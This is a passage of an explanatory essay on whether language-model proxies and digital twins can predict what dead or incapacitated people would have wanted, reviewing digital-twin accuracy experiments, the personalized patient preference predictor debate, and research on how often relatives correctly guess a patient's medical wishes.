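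She may also have thought it through at length and told no one. Critics of the P4 object that people convey much of what they want through gestures and facial expressions, and Earp and colleagues answer that developers can train models on video and sound as well as text. Video would capture a grimace at the mention of the crematorium if someone was filming, but no recording would capture thoughts she kept to herself.

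### How the base model fills the gap

A language model still produces an answer when the record is thin. In an invented example, 70 of 100 people who resemble the woman in age, region and background prefer burial, and 30 prefer cremation. Her record contains one relevant remark, that she'd hate to lie in the cold ground. Of the people who prefer cremation, 20% say this, compared with 10% of those who prefer burial.

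Then 6 of the 30 people who prefer cremation would have made the remark, and so would 7 of the 70 who prefer burial. Of these 13 people, 6 prefer cremation, so the remark raises the probability of cremation from 30% to 46%. Burial is still slightly more likely. If the proxy gives the likelier answer, its answer will be something like "Bury me, love, next to Mum and Dad."

The model would also have answered "burial" without the remark. The only thing she contributed pointed towards cremation, so the answer came from other people's preferences. Her children would hear it in her voice and assume that it came from her.

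The arithmetic is correct. If the numbers are right, 54% for burial is the best available estimate, and a relative who ignored what similar people want would guess worse on average. But the reply states burial as her wish when the odds are only slightly better than even, and it leaves out that her own words pointed the other way.

The result also depends heavily on who counts as similar. If the woman left the church at forty, and people who did that are evenly split, the same remark makes cremation 67% likely and reverses the answer. A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, so nobody can look up which group it placed her in. Experiments on living people provide some evidence that digital twins rely on demographics.

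Earp and colleagues discuss the worry that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the views most common in its original training data. They regard this as a technical problem, since builders can choose how many of the model's layers to update and how many times to repeat the training. Stronger training could indeed make the woman's remark count for more, and eventually the proxy would output "cremation". But that would be a confident answer based on one remark that is only weak evidence. Adjusting the training changes how much the model relies on her words relative to everyone else's, without adding to the record she left.

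### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani turns this into a general argument against the P4. She starts from its supporters' two aims, that the prediction should match what the patient would have chosen and that it should rest on evidence about that patient's own values instead of statistics about other people.

If the record contains the relevant evidence, a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) is unnecessary, because the family and doctors could read the evidence themselves. In one example, about a month before a car crash, Alice wrote to a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralyzed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 that predicts "Alice wouldn't want to be kept on life support" is right, but it adds nothing to her message and omits that she wrote it recently, to someone she trusted, during a long and serious conversation.

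If the record contains no evidence of the person's wishes, the model's answer is a guess. It might be based on a correlation between refusing life support and ordering Chinese takeout while watching horror films. Alice may happen to fit that pattern, but it has nothing to do with her reasons. Readers can't tell this from the reply, and Marchegiani notes that there is currently no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's output back to a particular message in its training data.

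She proposes a different tool, the Patient Preference Retriever. A doctor asks whether the patient would want to be kept alive in a certain condition. The system searches the record by similarity of meaning and returns passages in the patient's own words, each with its date, source and a link to the original. It sorts the passages by whether they favor or oppose treatment. In her sample output, Alice writes in a July 2021 email to her sister that living hooked up to machines is "not living", but in a November 2020 message to her partner she says she doesn't want to leave her children alone. The family and doctors then weigh the passages and decide.

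For the woman's children, this would be clearly better than "Bury me, love." They would see her remark about the cold ground, with its date, and that there was little else.

Marchegiani acknowledges that verbatim messages can expose an affair or secrets that friends told the patient, so she suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality might read the results first. She also acknowledges that the search can miss relevant passages and that conflicting evidence may leave the family undecided, although she thinks it is better for them to see a real conflict than to get false certainty.

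The retriever also relies on assumptions. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor among the signs that she might not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, and "My faith is a big part of who I am" among the signs that she might have wanted it. Both classifications are debatable. People can register as donors and still want doctors to do everything possible first, and the remark about faith depends on which faith it was and how she understood it. Every passage is genuine, but sorting them requires assumptions about what each one implies about her wishes. Readers can at least check the passages and disagree with the sorting.

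### When many weak clues point the same way

Marchegiani writes as if a record either contains the answer or doesn't. Her organ donor and faith examples suggest a third case, in which several passages bear on the question but none answers it alone.

Apart from her remark about the ground, the woman's life record contains other clues to whether she preferred cremation. She rarely visited her parents' grave, gave away most of her possessions at seventy because she didn't want to leave clutter behind, and swam every morning in the sea, which she called the only church she needed. The numbers here are again invented, and they leave out the remark about the ground. If each clue is one and a half times as likely to come from someone who prefers cremation as from someone who doesn't, one clue would raise the probability that she preferred it from 30% to only 39%, but six independent clues would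 together raise it to 83%.

Neither half of the dilemma fits this case well. The answer isn't written anywhere, so the children would have to notice all six clues among thousands of messages and weigh each sensibly. The retriever might not help much, since none of the clues mentions a funeral and a search for "burial or cremation" could miss them all. In Hattori's test, too, retrieval did worst on questions whose evidence was scattered across many conversations. But the model would be doing more than guessing from strangers' preferences, because the clues from her own life would have moved its estimate from 30% to 83%.

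Marchegiani could reply that linking sea swimming to cremation is no better than linking horror films to life support, since both links come from statistics about other people. This seems partly right, but interpreting any record, even a remark about cold ground, relies on general knowledge about people. It matters more whether the person would have recognized the clue as a reason. The woman might well have said that she belonged in the sea, but nobody would give liking takeout as a reason to be cremated. A model can use both kinds of clue without distinguishing them, so its users need to see which ones it relied on.

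Earp and colleagues are more optimistic. They want the P4 to infer a person's "underlying preference structure" from many kinds of data, including data that don't mention medicine. They argue mainly by analogy that because language models can already infer people's non-medical preferences quite accurately, they should be able to infer medical ones too, given suitable data. They haven't yet completed and tested a prototype of their own, and they agree that only experiments can settle the matter. Their argument shows that inference from indirect clues is worth trying, but not yet that it works for grave decisions.

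Their paper came out a month before Marchegiani's, so it doesn't respond to her, but one of its suggestions bears on her argument. They think a P4 could give reasons for its predictions, which the family could then examine. For instance, it might cite an email from June 1990 in which John told Jack that he would never want to be kept alive in the state Jack's father was in after a stroke. However, language models can invent emails, and even a real email may not be what produced the prediction. The family would have to look up the email themselves, which is what Marchegiani recommends. Her argument is strongest for this kind of record, where one passage provides most of the evidence.

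Researchers can in principle test whether a model can combine several clues. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* describes a study in which GPT-4 saw one, three or five choices that a patient had made between two donor kidneys, and had to predict another choice by the same patient. The researchers generated the 605 synthetic patients from a statistical model of real patients' answers, which gave each one fixed preferences. This task is much simpler than interpreting a life record, because every clue is the same kind of choice as the one to predict, and shame, jokes and changes of heart can't interfere.

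Whether the clues are independent may be the hardest thing to judge in a real record. The 83% probability of cremation depends on each of the six clues adding new information about the woman. But they could all stem from one bad year after her mother's funeral, when she avoided the grave, cleared out the house and started swimming to get through the mornings. In that case they amount to roughly one clue, and the probability of cremation is only about 39%. Her sister might know this immediately, but a model could work it out only if someone had mentioned it in a message.

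## Experiments that compare digital twins with living people

If the woman who swam in the sea every morning were still alive, her children could check the model's answer about burial or cremation by asking her. Researchers run this kind of check on digital twins of living people. They collect a record of a person, hold back some of the person's answers, and count how often the twin matches them. The questions mostly come from surveys and laboratory games, because those are easy to score.

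A model given no information about a person can still guess many of their answers correctly, so a twin's high score means little by itself. The useful comparison is between a twin given a full record of the person and one given only a few facts, or none.

### A two-hour interview

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built digital twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant first talked for about two hours to an AI interviewer, which followed a script about their life story, family, health, money and politics and ended by asking what they valued most. Their answers averaged about 6,500 words per person. They then completed the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, a personality test, and five economic games played for real money. Two weeks later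 they repeated everything except the interview.

To create a twin, the researchers pasted the transcript into the prompt and told the model to imitate the participant. For comparison, they made other twins from different information. They used GPT-4o at first and later repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. The interview had already covered 27 of the GSS questions almost word for word, so they dropped those and scored the twins on the remaining 150. The percentages below are the share of a twin's answers that exactly matched the participant's own.

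| What the model saw | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, race, gender and politics | 56.2% | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 56.2% | 59.7% | 0.76 |
| Their other survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% | 0.88 |
| The interview | 65.6% | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| The interview and their other survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% | 0.92 |

Predicting the most common answer in the sample for every participant would have been right 59.3% of the time. Opus 5.5 barely beat that with demographic facts, and GPT-4o did worse. Participants' one-paragraph descriptions of themselves didn't help either. This is discouraging for griefbots built from a relative's short description, like the ones Manning and colleagues made.

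The interview added about nine points. Some of that gain came from looking up answers in the transcript. A language model that read 200 of the transcripts judged that participants had stated the answer to about one GSS question in ten, and had stated or implied it for about four in ten. It put the stated-or-implied share at 70% for facts and behavior but only 24% for social and moral attitudes, where participants almost never stated the answer outright. A proxy is therefore more reliable about whether a man had a boss than about what he thought was right. The interview twins still beat the demographic ones by about five points on questions that the transcript didn't seem to cover, and Park and colleagues don't fully understand why.

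The participants' way of talking contributed very little to accuracy. When the researchers replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary that kept the facts but removed the person's own wording, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. So a proxy could lose almost all of a father's style and still predict his opinions about as well.

Outsiders can't fully check these results because the researchers have not released the interviews, which are hard to anonymize. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, after they had collected the data.

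### Normalized accuracy

Papers that cite this study usually give its result as somewhere between 83% and 86%. Those figures come from the GPT-4o twins and are normalized:

normalized accuracy = the twin's accuracy ÷ the person's agreement with their own earlier answers

Participants who retook the GSS after two weeks gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. The Opus 5.5 interview twins matched the participants' first answers 69.4% of the time, and 69.4 divided by 79.5 is 0.87. (The table has 0.88 because it averages the ratios of individual participants.) The twins got about three in ten answers wrong, or about 46 of the 150, though someone who reads "88%" might reasonably assume they got only about one in eight wrong.

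Normalizing is reasonable because no twin can reliably predict someone who answers the same question differently every time. But the scale makes weak predictions look strong. Predicting the most common answer for everyone, with no information about any individual, would score about 0.75. The interview twins closed half the gap between that score and a person's own consistency, and the twins with both interview and survey answers closed two thirds of it. Park and colleagues now lead with the raw percentages and give the normalized ones in the supplement, which seems right.

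If a twin built on a recent model gives a family a wrong answer, asking again will not help much, because the model usually repeats its answers, including the wrong ones. When the researchers ran 200 of the Opus 5.5 interview twins twice, the twins gave the same answer to 96% of the GSS questions, while the participants themselves were consistent on only 80%. The GPT-4o twins repeated 79% of their answers.

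### Choices with money at stake

The economic games come closer to real decisions than the survey does. Participants decided, for instance, how much money to give another person or entrust to them, and their choices affected a bonus of up to $10. The researchers scaled every choice from 0 to 1 and measured how far each twin's choice was from the participant's.

Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an average error of 0.28. The Opus 5.5 twins had an error of 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with the interview, and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers together. The two-hour interview about a participant's life therefore did not improve predictions of how they would treat another person's money. When participants chose again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21, so a better method could still reduce the error somewhat.

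Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves and what values they express, but not how they act when money or reputation is involved. If so, this matters a good deal for a proxy that relatives consult about dividing an inheritance. A father may have talked about fairness all his life and still have intended to leave the larger share to the child who visited. The games in these experiments involve small sums and strangers, and a record may predict generosity within a family better, but nobody tested that.

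### New questions for the same people

Researchers can also build digital twins from survey answers. In 2025 Toubia and colleagues published Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans each answered more than 500 questions over four sessions. The questions covered demographics, personality, mental abilities, attitudes to money and common errors of judgment. In a first test, the twins were about 72% accurate, or 88% normalized, but the test did not compare them with twins built only from demographics.

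Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies measuring 164 outcomes, and 1,784 took part. The topics included hiring by algorithm, online privacy, sharing misinformation and luxury shopping. The twins ran on GPT-4.1. Many of the questions were new, so their results couldn't have been in the model's training data.

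| What the model saw | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| The full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer is to the person's on the answer scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833 for that question. This measure gives partial credit for answers that don't match, whereas Park and colleagues counted only exact matches, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. Partial credit also explains why random answers score as high as 0.629.

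The base model with no personal data beat random answers by 0.105. Giving it the person's full record of more than 500 answers added another 0.014. The difference between using the full record and using 14 demographic facts was small enough to be due to chance.

Stronger models didn't change this. Peng and colleagues repeated the test with several models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data, and Centaur, a model trained to predict behavior in psychology experiments. Ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero had the best overall results, at 0.752 for accuracy and 0.232 for correlation. They didn't test a model as recent as Opus 5.5.

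### High accuracy, weak correlation

The same twins can have a respectable-sounding accuracy of 0.75 and a poor-sounding correlation of 0.20. In the invented example below, three people rate four statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), and their twins all give the same answers as each other.

| Statement | Anna | Ben | Carol | All three twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors should tell patients the truth | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
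| I'd want my family near me at the end | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| I'd hate to be a burden on my children | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| I'd like a big funeral | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The twins are off by half a point on average, which gives an accuracy of 0.92. Anna's column and the last column rise and fall together almost perfectly (the correlation is 0.98), because most people care more about having their family near than about a big funeral. The same is true of Ben's and Carol's columns.

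Reading across a row gives a different result. Carol is the only one of the three who might like a fairly big funeral, but all the twins give the same answer, so their answers contain no information about how the three people differ. Peng and colleagues count such cases as a correlation of zero, and their figure of 0.197 is an average of correlations across rows like these. Carol's children already know what people in general want, so they need to know how she differs from other people.

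One General Social Survey question in Park and colleagues' study was whether it would be acceptable for a police officer to strike a man who had said vulgar and obscene things. The GPT-4o interview twins gave the same answer as their human counterparts in 94% of cases. Their normalized accuracy was 1.0, meaning they matched the participants as often as the participants matched their own answers when asked again. But the correlation between the twins' answers and the participants' was -0.01. Nearly everyone disapproves, so the twins scored perfectly without identifying any of the people who don't.

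Correlation can also improve while accuracy barely changes. For a question about feeling a lack of control, Peng and colleagues found that the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Suppose two people would answer 2 and 4. Demographic twins might give 3 and 3, and full twins might give 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point per person, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. This would be a limited gain for a dead person's family, who would learn that their mother felt less in control than most women like her, but not what answer she would have given.

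Correlations between people were much higher on the GSS than in the 19 new studies. On questions with ordered answers, they averaged 0.57 for the interview twins with Opus 5.5, compared with 0.76 for participants against their own retest. These figures estimate the correlation between underlying attitudes, and such estimates tend to be somewhat higher than ordinary correlations. The newer model can't fully explain the difference, since even GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1, scored above 0.20 on most GSS questions. The subjects probably matter more. A two-hour conversation about religion, politics and family covers subjects close to those in the GSS, while a personality test is little help in predicting whether someone would accept an algorithm's hiring decision. A proxy will do best on subjects close to those in its record, and most people don't discuss their own funeral in their messages.

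### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues described five patterns in their twins' errors. Each would affect a proxy of a dead person somewhat differently.

The first pattern is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins stay too close to the base model. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin with the full record differed from a twin with no personal data by 0.175 on average, but from the actual person by 0.252. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Such a proxy would make an unusual person seem more ordinary. For example, if the father who quarreled with his son had an explosive temper, his proxy might sound only annoyed.

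Digital twins therefore portray people with extreme personalities least accurately. In Park and colleagues' study, the personality scores of the demographic twins had only 42% of the spread found among the participants, so the twins of very anxious and very calm people scored much alike. For twins built with the interview and survey answers, the figure was 82%. Some of this flattening is sensible forecasting, because guessing near the middle reduces the average error when the evidence is weak. But it gives a poor portrait of someone whose family remembers him for being extreme.

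Stereotyping is the tendency to answer as a typical member of the person's demographic group would. The full twins differed from the demographic twins by only 0.132, less than they differed from the twins with no personal data. Stereotyping is hard to avoid with a record as thin as the one about the woman's funeral, but GPT-4.1 still relied on the demographic group when it had 500 of a person's answers. A woman who left the church at forty could have mentioned it repeatedly, and her proxy could still answer that she would want hymns.

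Opus 5.5 did better on both counts. Park and colleagues found in similar tests that its twins, given the interview and survey answers, matched their own person's answers 73% of the time and those of a twin with no personal data 64% of the time. They also agreed slightly more often with the person than with a demographic prediction. This is encouraging, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to the model. Those twins had seen the participant's other GSS answers, so they were predicting one attitude from many similar ones, and few people leave behind a completed GSS.

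The third distortion is representation bias: twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. In the 19 studies, they did better for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. People who are very devout or who never attend services would tend to get worse proxies, though their families might most want to get their funeral instructions right. With Opus 5.5 and richer records, most of these gaps shrank on the GSS, but the gap for religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points.

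The twins' answers also differed from those of their human counterparts in consistent directions, which Peng and colleagues list under ideological biases. The twins were more likely to say that people are fair and can be trusted, more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and less bothered by targeted advertising. They did poorly on questions where one answer makes a better impression, and seemed to favor that answer. In the case of the father who wrongly believed his son was a thief, a more trusting proxy might come closer to his considered wishes, but only by luck. If the son had really stolen the money, the same bias would produce forgiveness that the father never felt. Similarly, the twins' greater acceptance of technology could give a man who disliked computers a proxy that expresses no objection to them.

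Hyper-rationality, the last of the five, means that twins know more and choose more sensibly than the people they model. The twins answered factual questions about fees and surcharges almost perfectly when the people didn't, and they failed to reproduce some well-known errors of judgment. A father's proxy might recommend selling the house when prices peak, though the father would have sold it to the first young couple who admired the garden. Richer records didn't reduce this distortion in Park and colleagues' games. Neither did fine-tuning on other participants' choices, which instead made the twins too generous.

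The one exception was a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected, which the twins showed in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one. The classic result was probably in the model's training data. A proxy that makes a human-like error of judgment may therefore be reproducing a published finding.

### Better records

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built digital twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, whose data was not collected for making twins. The panel has interviewed households for 41 years, and its 2023 round alone holds more than 900 answers per person. The study used three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and scored the twins on 183 held-out questions.

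The models received either the raw questions and answers or a written summary of the person. With the full record, all three models were more accurate when given the raw version. Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, measured as closeness on the scale. Qwen 3 had the highest correlation between people, 0.590, about three times the correlation in the 19 new studies. But the held-out questions came from the same panel as the record, so the twins probably had many closely related answers to work from.

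Other researchers found less difference between raw records and summaries. Peng and colleagues cut their records to about a tenth of the length and got very similar results, and Park and colleagues' results fell by less than a point when they used bullet-point summaries of the interviews. So the layered memories that Shi and colleagues built may not make results much worse on average. But a summary can still be misleading in a particular case, such as when it turns three jokes into "he was attached to the house".

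More material also brings diminishing returns. Kinzinger and Hartmann ranked the panel's questions by how much information their answers provided, and found that the top three quarters gave most of the benefit. Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, and accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. This suggests that ten years of messages won't necessarily be more useful than one year, and that a single long conversation on the right subject could be more useful than either.

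In the German data, asking the model to reason before answering improved its ordering of people but did not change its accuracy. On the GSS, Park and colleagues found that extra reasoning did not change the accuracy of Opus 5.5.

### Whether a twin can replace asking

Companies that sell digital twins hope that customers can use them in place of some human respondents. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested how many respondents the twins could replace. They reconstructed 12 behavioral studies from the Twin-2K-500 data and added one on how members of political parties see each other. They chose the added study to favor the twins, because a person's party is directly relevant to the answers.

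If someone shuffled the digital twins' answers among the people they represent, the average would stay the same. So twins can reproduce an average perfectly and still carry no information about any individual. Wang and colleagues found that twins could reproduce average human effects but revealed little about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer records improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of people a researcher needs to ask.

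A market researcher can tolerate this to some extent by asking a smaller group of real people and using their answers to correct the twins' average, but a family that wants to know about one dead man has no such group to ask.

### Fifteen seconds a question

A twin that matched every answer in these experiments would have matched only survey answers. The median participant in Park and colleagues' study finished the first round of surveys in 55 minutes. The GSS and the personality test together had more than 220 questions, which leaves about 15 seconds for each. Nobody gave the participants new facts or asked them to think over their answers for a week. None of the held-out questions tested whether a twin could predict a person's considered wishes.

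Participants changed about a fifth of their GSS answers within two weeks. Normalized accuracy treats all these changes as noise, and most probably were. But some people may have thought about a question between rounds and come back with a better answer. A twin that predicted the better answer would count as wrong, because the researchers took the first round as the truth. When they scored the interview twins against the second round instead, accuracy dropped by about one point, so there is no sign that the twins were anticipating second thoughts.

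The living participants also supplied their data on purpose, knowing that researchers would use it to simulate them, and they could withdraw it later. When an answer seemed incomplete, the AI interviewer asked follow-up questions, about 80 per person on average. The man who lived an hour from his brother and never visited left no such interview. An interviewer might have asked him why he never visited, and an honest answer would have told his brother more than his absence over twenty years did. Results from these interviews therefore probably overstate what a proxy could do with ordinary messages, though no experiment described here measured the difference.

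*Identity from the Outside* (2026), which proposes a research program for AI copies of personalities, calls the interview study the strongest evidence so far that a model can match a specific person, though only on a deliberately narrow measure. The researchers compared recorded answers. They didn't ask people who knew the participants to talk to the twins, or follow anyone for years.

The wording of the questions also limits the evidence. One GSS question asks whether the law should allow doctors to end the life of a patient with an incurable disease if the patient and family request it. The GPT-4o interview twins matched the answers of 74% of participants, with a correlation of 0.35. But someone can support that law and still want doctors to try everything if they were the patient.

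## Medical decisions made for patients who cannot speak

Medical researchers have long asked people what they would want doctors to do if they were the patient. They also ask a relative to guess the answer, because hospitals depend on such guesses. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital couldn't make an important decision about their care when doctors needed one. A surrogate, usually a husband, wife or child, then has to say what the patient would have chosen.

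Deciding for a patient who cannot speak is the closest well-studied parallel to asking a proxy what a dead person wanted. Lives may depend on the decision, and the surrogate has only memories, the patient's past remarks and perhaps a few documents to go on. An advance directive, in which people write down the treatment they would want, could often settle the matter, but most people never write one, and many directives are too vague for the decision that comes up.

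### How often relatives are right

Researchers cannot ask a patient in a coma whether the family chose correctly, so they describe an imaginary illness to people who can still speak for themselves and ask which treatments they would want. A relative separately predicts their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reproduces a typical scenario. Participants imagine that a major stroke has left them in a coma and on a breathing machine, and that after a few months the doctor thinks they are unlikely to wake. They then say whether anyone should try to revive them if their heart stops. The relative's prediction counts as correct if it matches the participant's answer.

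*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which surrogates predicted what treatment patients would want. The studies used 151 scenarios and collected 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed, and several studies found that physicians did worse than either.

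In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020) found that surrogates were less accurate when the possible outcome was a physical or mental impairment than when it was death. They tested only 22 surrogates, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But its direction is discouraging for personality proxies, because families will mostly ask them about matters less stark than death.

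Some surrogates may not be trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study, mainly of white, educated American women, in which 78% of surrogates thought more about the patient's well-being than the patient's preferences. A daughter who picks the treatment she thinks is best for her father will score badly whenever he would have chosen differently, even if she knows what he would have said.

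### Better than a coin, no better than a rule

Some later papers describe surrogates as much less accurate than this. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) write that surrogates' accuracy is "only slightly greater than chance", citing the 2006 review among other sources, and later that it seems to "hover around chance". The review doesn't support this if chance means tossing a coin. A coin would be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question, and surrogates did 18 percentage points better. With so many answers, luck would be unlikely to shift the coin's score by more than a point or two.

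But a coin flip is too easy to beat, so, as with digital twins, the more informative comparison is with someone who knows what most people want and nothing about this person. Shalowitz and colleagues made that comparison in 2007, using a single rule based on published surveys of Americans. The rule predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. Many of the scenarios gave no percentages, so the researchers had the rule predict refusal when the wording was pessimistic and acceptance when it was optimistic.

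They then applied the rule to the scenarios from the earlier studies that it could cover. Without using any information about the individual patient, it was right in 78.5% of cases. The surrogates, who had known the patients for decades, were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the ones the researchers had to leave out.

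Surrogates and the rule can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, though. In an invented example, 78 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 22 would accept it. The rule predicts refusal for everyone, so it is right about the 78 and wrong about the 22. Surrogates might be right about 66 of the 78 and 12 of the 22, which also makes 78. They would have correctly identified 12 patients who wanted the treatment, but misjudged 12 who didn't. The published averages aren't enough to tell whether real surrogates do this. If they do, they know something valuable about individual patients that overall accuracy doesn't measure.

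### Relatives' own wishes

When relatives don't know what the patient wants, they seem to rely on what they would want themselves. *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (Fagerlin et al., 2001) asked surrogates to predict a close relative's or friend's choices and to state their own for the same scenarios. The predictions were closer to the surrogates' own wishes than to those of the relative or friend.

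Projection of this kind is reasonable. If 70% of people want a treatment, two people picked at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and family members probably agree more often. But projection fails when their wishes differ. The daughter whose father had quarreled with her brother might predict that her father would have relented because she would have, and she could sincerely believe that she was remembering him.

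Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand were no more accurate than those who had not. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025), a more recent survey of the evidence, reports that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know. The question is still open, because the survey also cites some studies in which planning for future care did improve predictions. Part of the trouble may be that families talk in general terms. "I don't want to be a vegetable" is clear enough about a permanent coma but not about antibiotics for someone with moderate dementia.

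### What partners think they know

Meier and colleagues compared how well people know their partners' wishes with how well they think they know them. They used a Swiss survey from 2019 and 2020 in which both members of a couple answered questions about the end of life. The 667 respondents, all aged 50 or over, rated on a four-point scale how important 11 things would be to their partner in the last six months of life. They also predicted their partner's choices about three medical treatments.

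| What the partner wanted | Respondents who were wrong |
|---|---|
| Choosing where to die | 41.8% |
| Not dying alone | 30.4% |
| Reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms | 30.4% |
| Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) | 27.3% |
| Spiritual or religious support | 26.4% |
| Not being a burden | 13.8% |
| Life-prolonging treatment when recovery is unlikely | 8.4% |
| Living without pain | 7.5% |

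An importance rating counted as wrong if the respondent thought a wish was important to the partner when it wasn't, or the reverse. By this measure, respondents were right about 8.6 of the 11 wishes on average, but they matched the partner's exact rating for only 5.1.

Partners predicted best where nearly everyone wants the same thing. Some 94.6% of participants would refuse life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to recover the ability to decide. Their partners predicted this choice correctly 81.3% of the time, and about a tenth said they had no idea. Assuming that everyone would refuse would have been correct more often. People's wishes about where to die vary more, and two in five respondents were wrong about what their partner wanted.

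More than 80% of respondents nevertheless said that they knew their partner's wishes "rather well" or "very well". Those who claimed to know the partner's general wishes very well matched about 0.7 more of the 11 ratings than those who claimed little or no knowledge. For medical treatment, the advantage was about half a question out of three. But 42% of the confident respondents were wrong about where their partner wanted to die, almost the same as in the whole sample. The real figures may be somewhat worse, since Meier and colleagues suspect that some couples filled in the questionnaire together.

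### Relatives as judges of a proxy

Suppose a builder asks a widow to check her husband's proxy by marking each yes-or-no answer right or wrong. If she is as accurate as the average surrogate, she will be right about his wishes 68% of the time, so she will reject 32% of the answers from a perfect proxy. She would accept every answer from a proxy that repeated her own guesses, even though 32% of them would be wrong. If the builder adjusts the perfect proxy until she is satisfied, its answers will move away from her husband's wishes and towards her idea of them.

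Her approval is still some evidence that the proxy is right. If the proxy is right 70% of the time, she is right 68% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 57% of the questions and be right on 83% of those. But their mistakes are probably related. She may have chosen the messages or written the description that the builder used to make the proxy, and both she and the base model may fall back on what most people want. If so, her agreement is much weaker evidence.

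She is a far better judge when she remembers something specific. If her husband told her last spring that he never wanted to be in a hospital again, she has evidence that the proxy may lack, and she should overrule the proxy. Her sense that an answer "sounds right" is much weaker evidence when they never discussed the matter.

*Substituted Judgment* (Torke, Alexander and Lantos, 2008) takes the evidence about surrogates as a reason to doubt the moral basis of substituted judgment altogether. Others conclude instead that if it matters to choose as the patient would have chosen, and relatives are bad at it, someone should build a better way to predict the patient's choice.

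### Predicting a patient from other patients

In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues proposed refining their rule with data on which treatments different kinds of people want. They imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. A clinician enters his condition and characteristics into a computer, which looks up what similar people would want. If 90% of them would refuse antibiotics, that is strong evidence that he would too.

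Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed this in 2014 as the Patient Preference Predictor. It would use a large survey of people's backgrounds, health, attitudes and experiences, and the treatments they would choose in imaginary scenarios. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler saw several ways to use its predictions. Doctors and relatives could discuss a prediction, or follow it unless a surrogate objected. In the strongest version, they would follow it unless there was a compelling reason to think it conflicted with the patient's values.

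*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 78.9% of 1,169 respondents wanted such a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% didn't. But in the 16 academic publications they reviewed, Refolo and colleagues found more arguments against predictors than for them.

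One of the main objections is that a prediction from other people's choices ignores the patient's own reasons. Earp and colleagues answered it in 2024 by proposing the personalized version, the P4. Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue tube feeding. Even if a population model showed that most young women of her background would refuse it, a P4 trained on her own writing might predict that she would want it to continue.

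The P4 could learn from emails, blog posts and health records, but also from material people produce specifically for it, such as answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses or choices in a phone game that makes players trade one value against another. It would also predict how S would want others to make the decision, including how much say her family should have, and how sure she would be. Most dead people's records contain only emails, posts and health records, which are probably the least useful material for predicting medical choices.

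One version of the P4 would also use what relatives say about the patient's preferences. That may help on average, but it brings the relatives' projections into the model. If S's parents supplied most of that information, a prediction that agreed with them wouldn't independently support their side of the quarrel.

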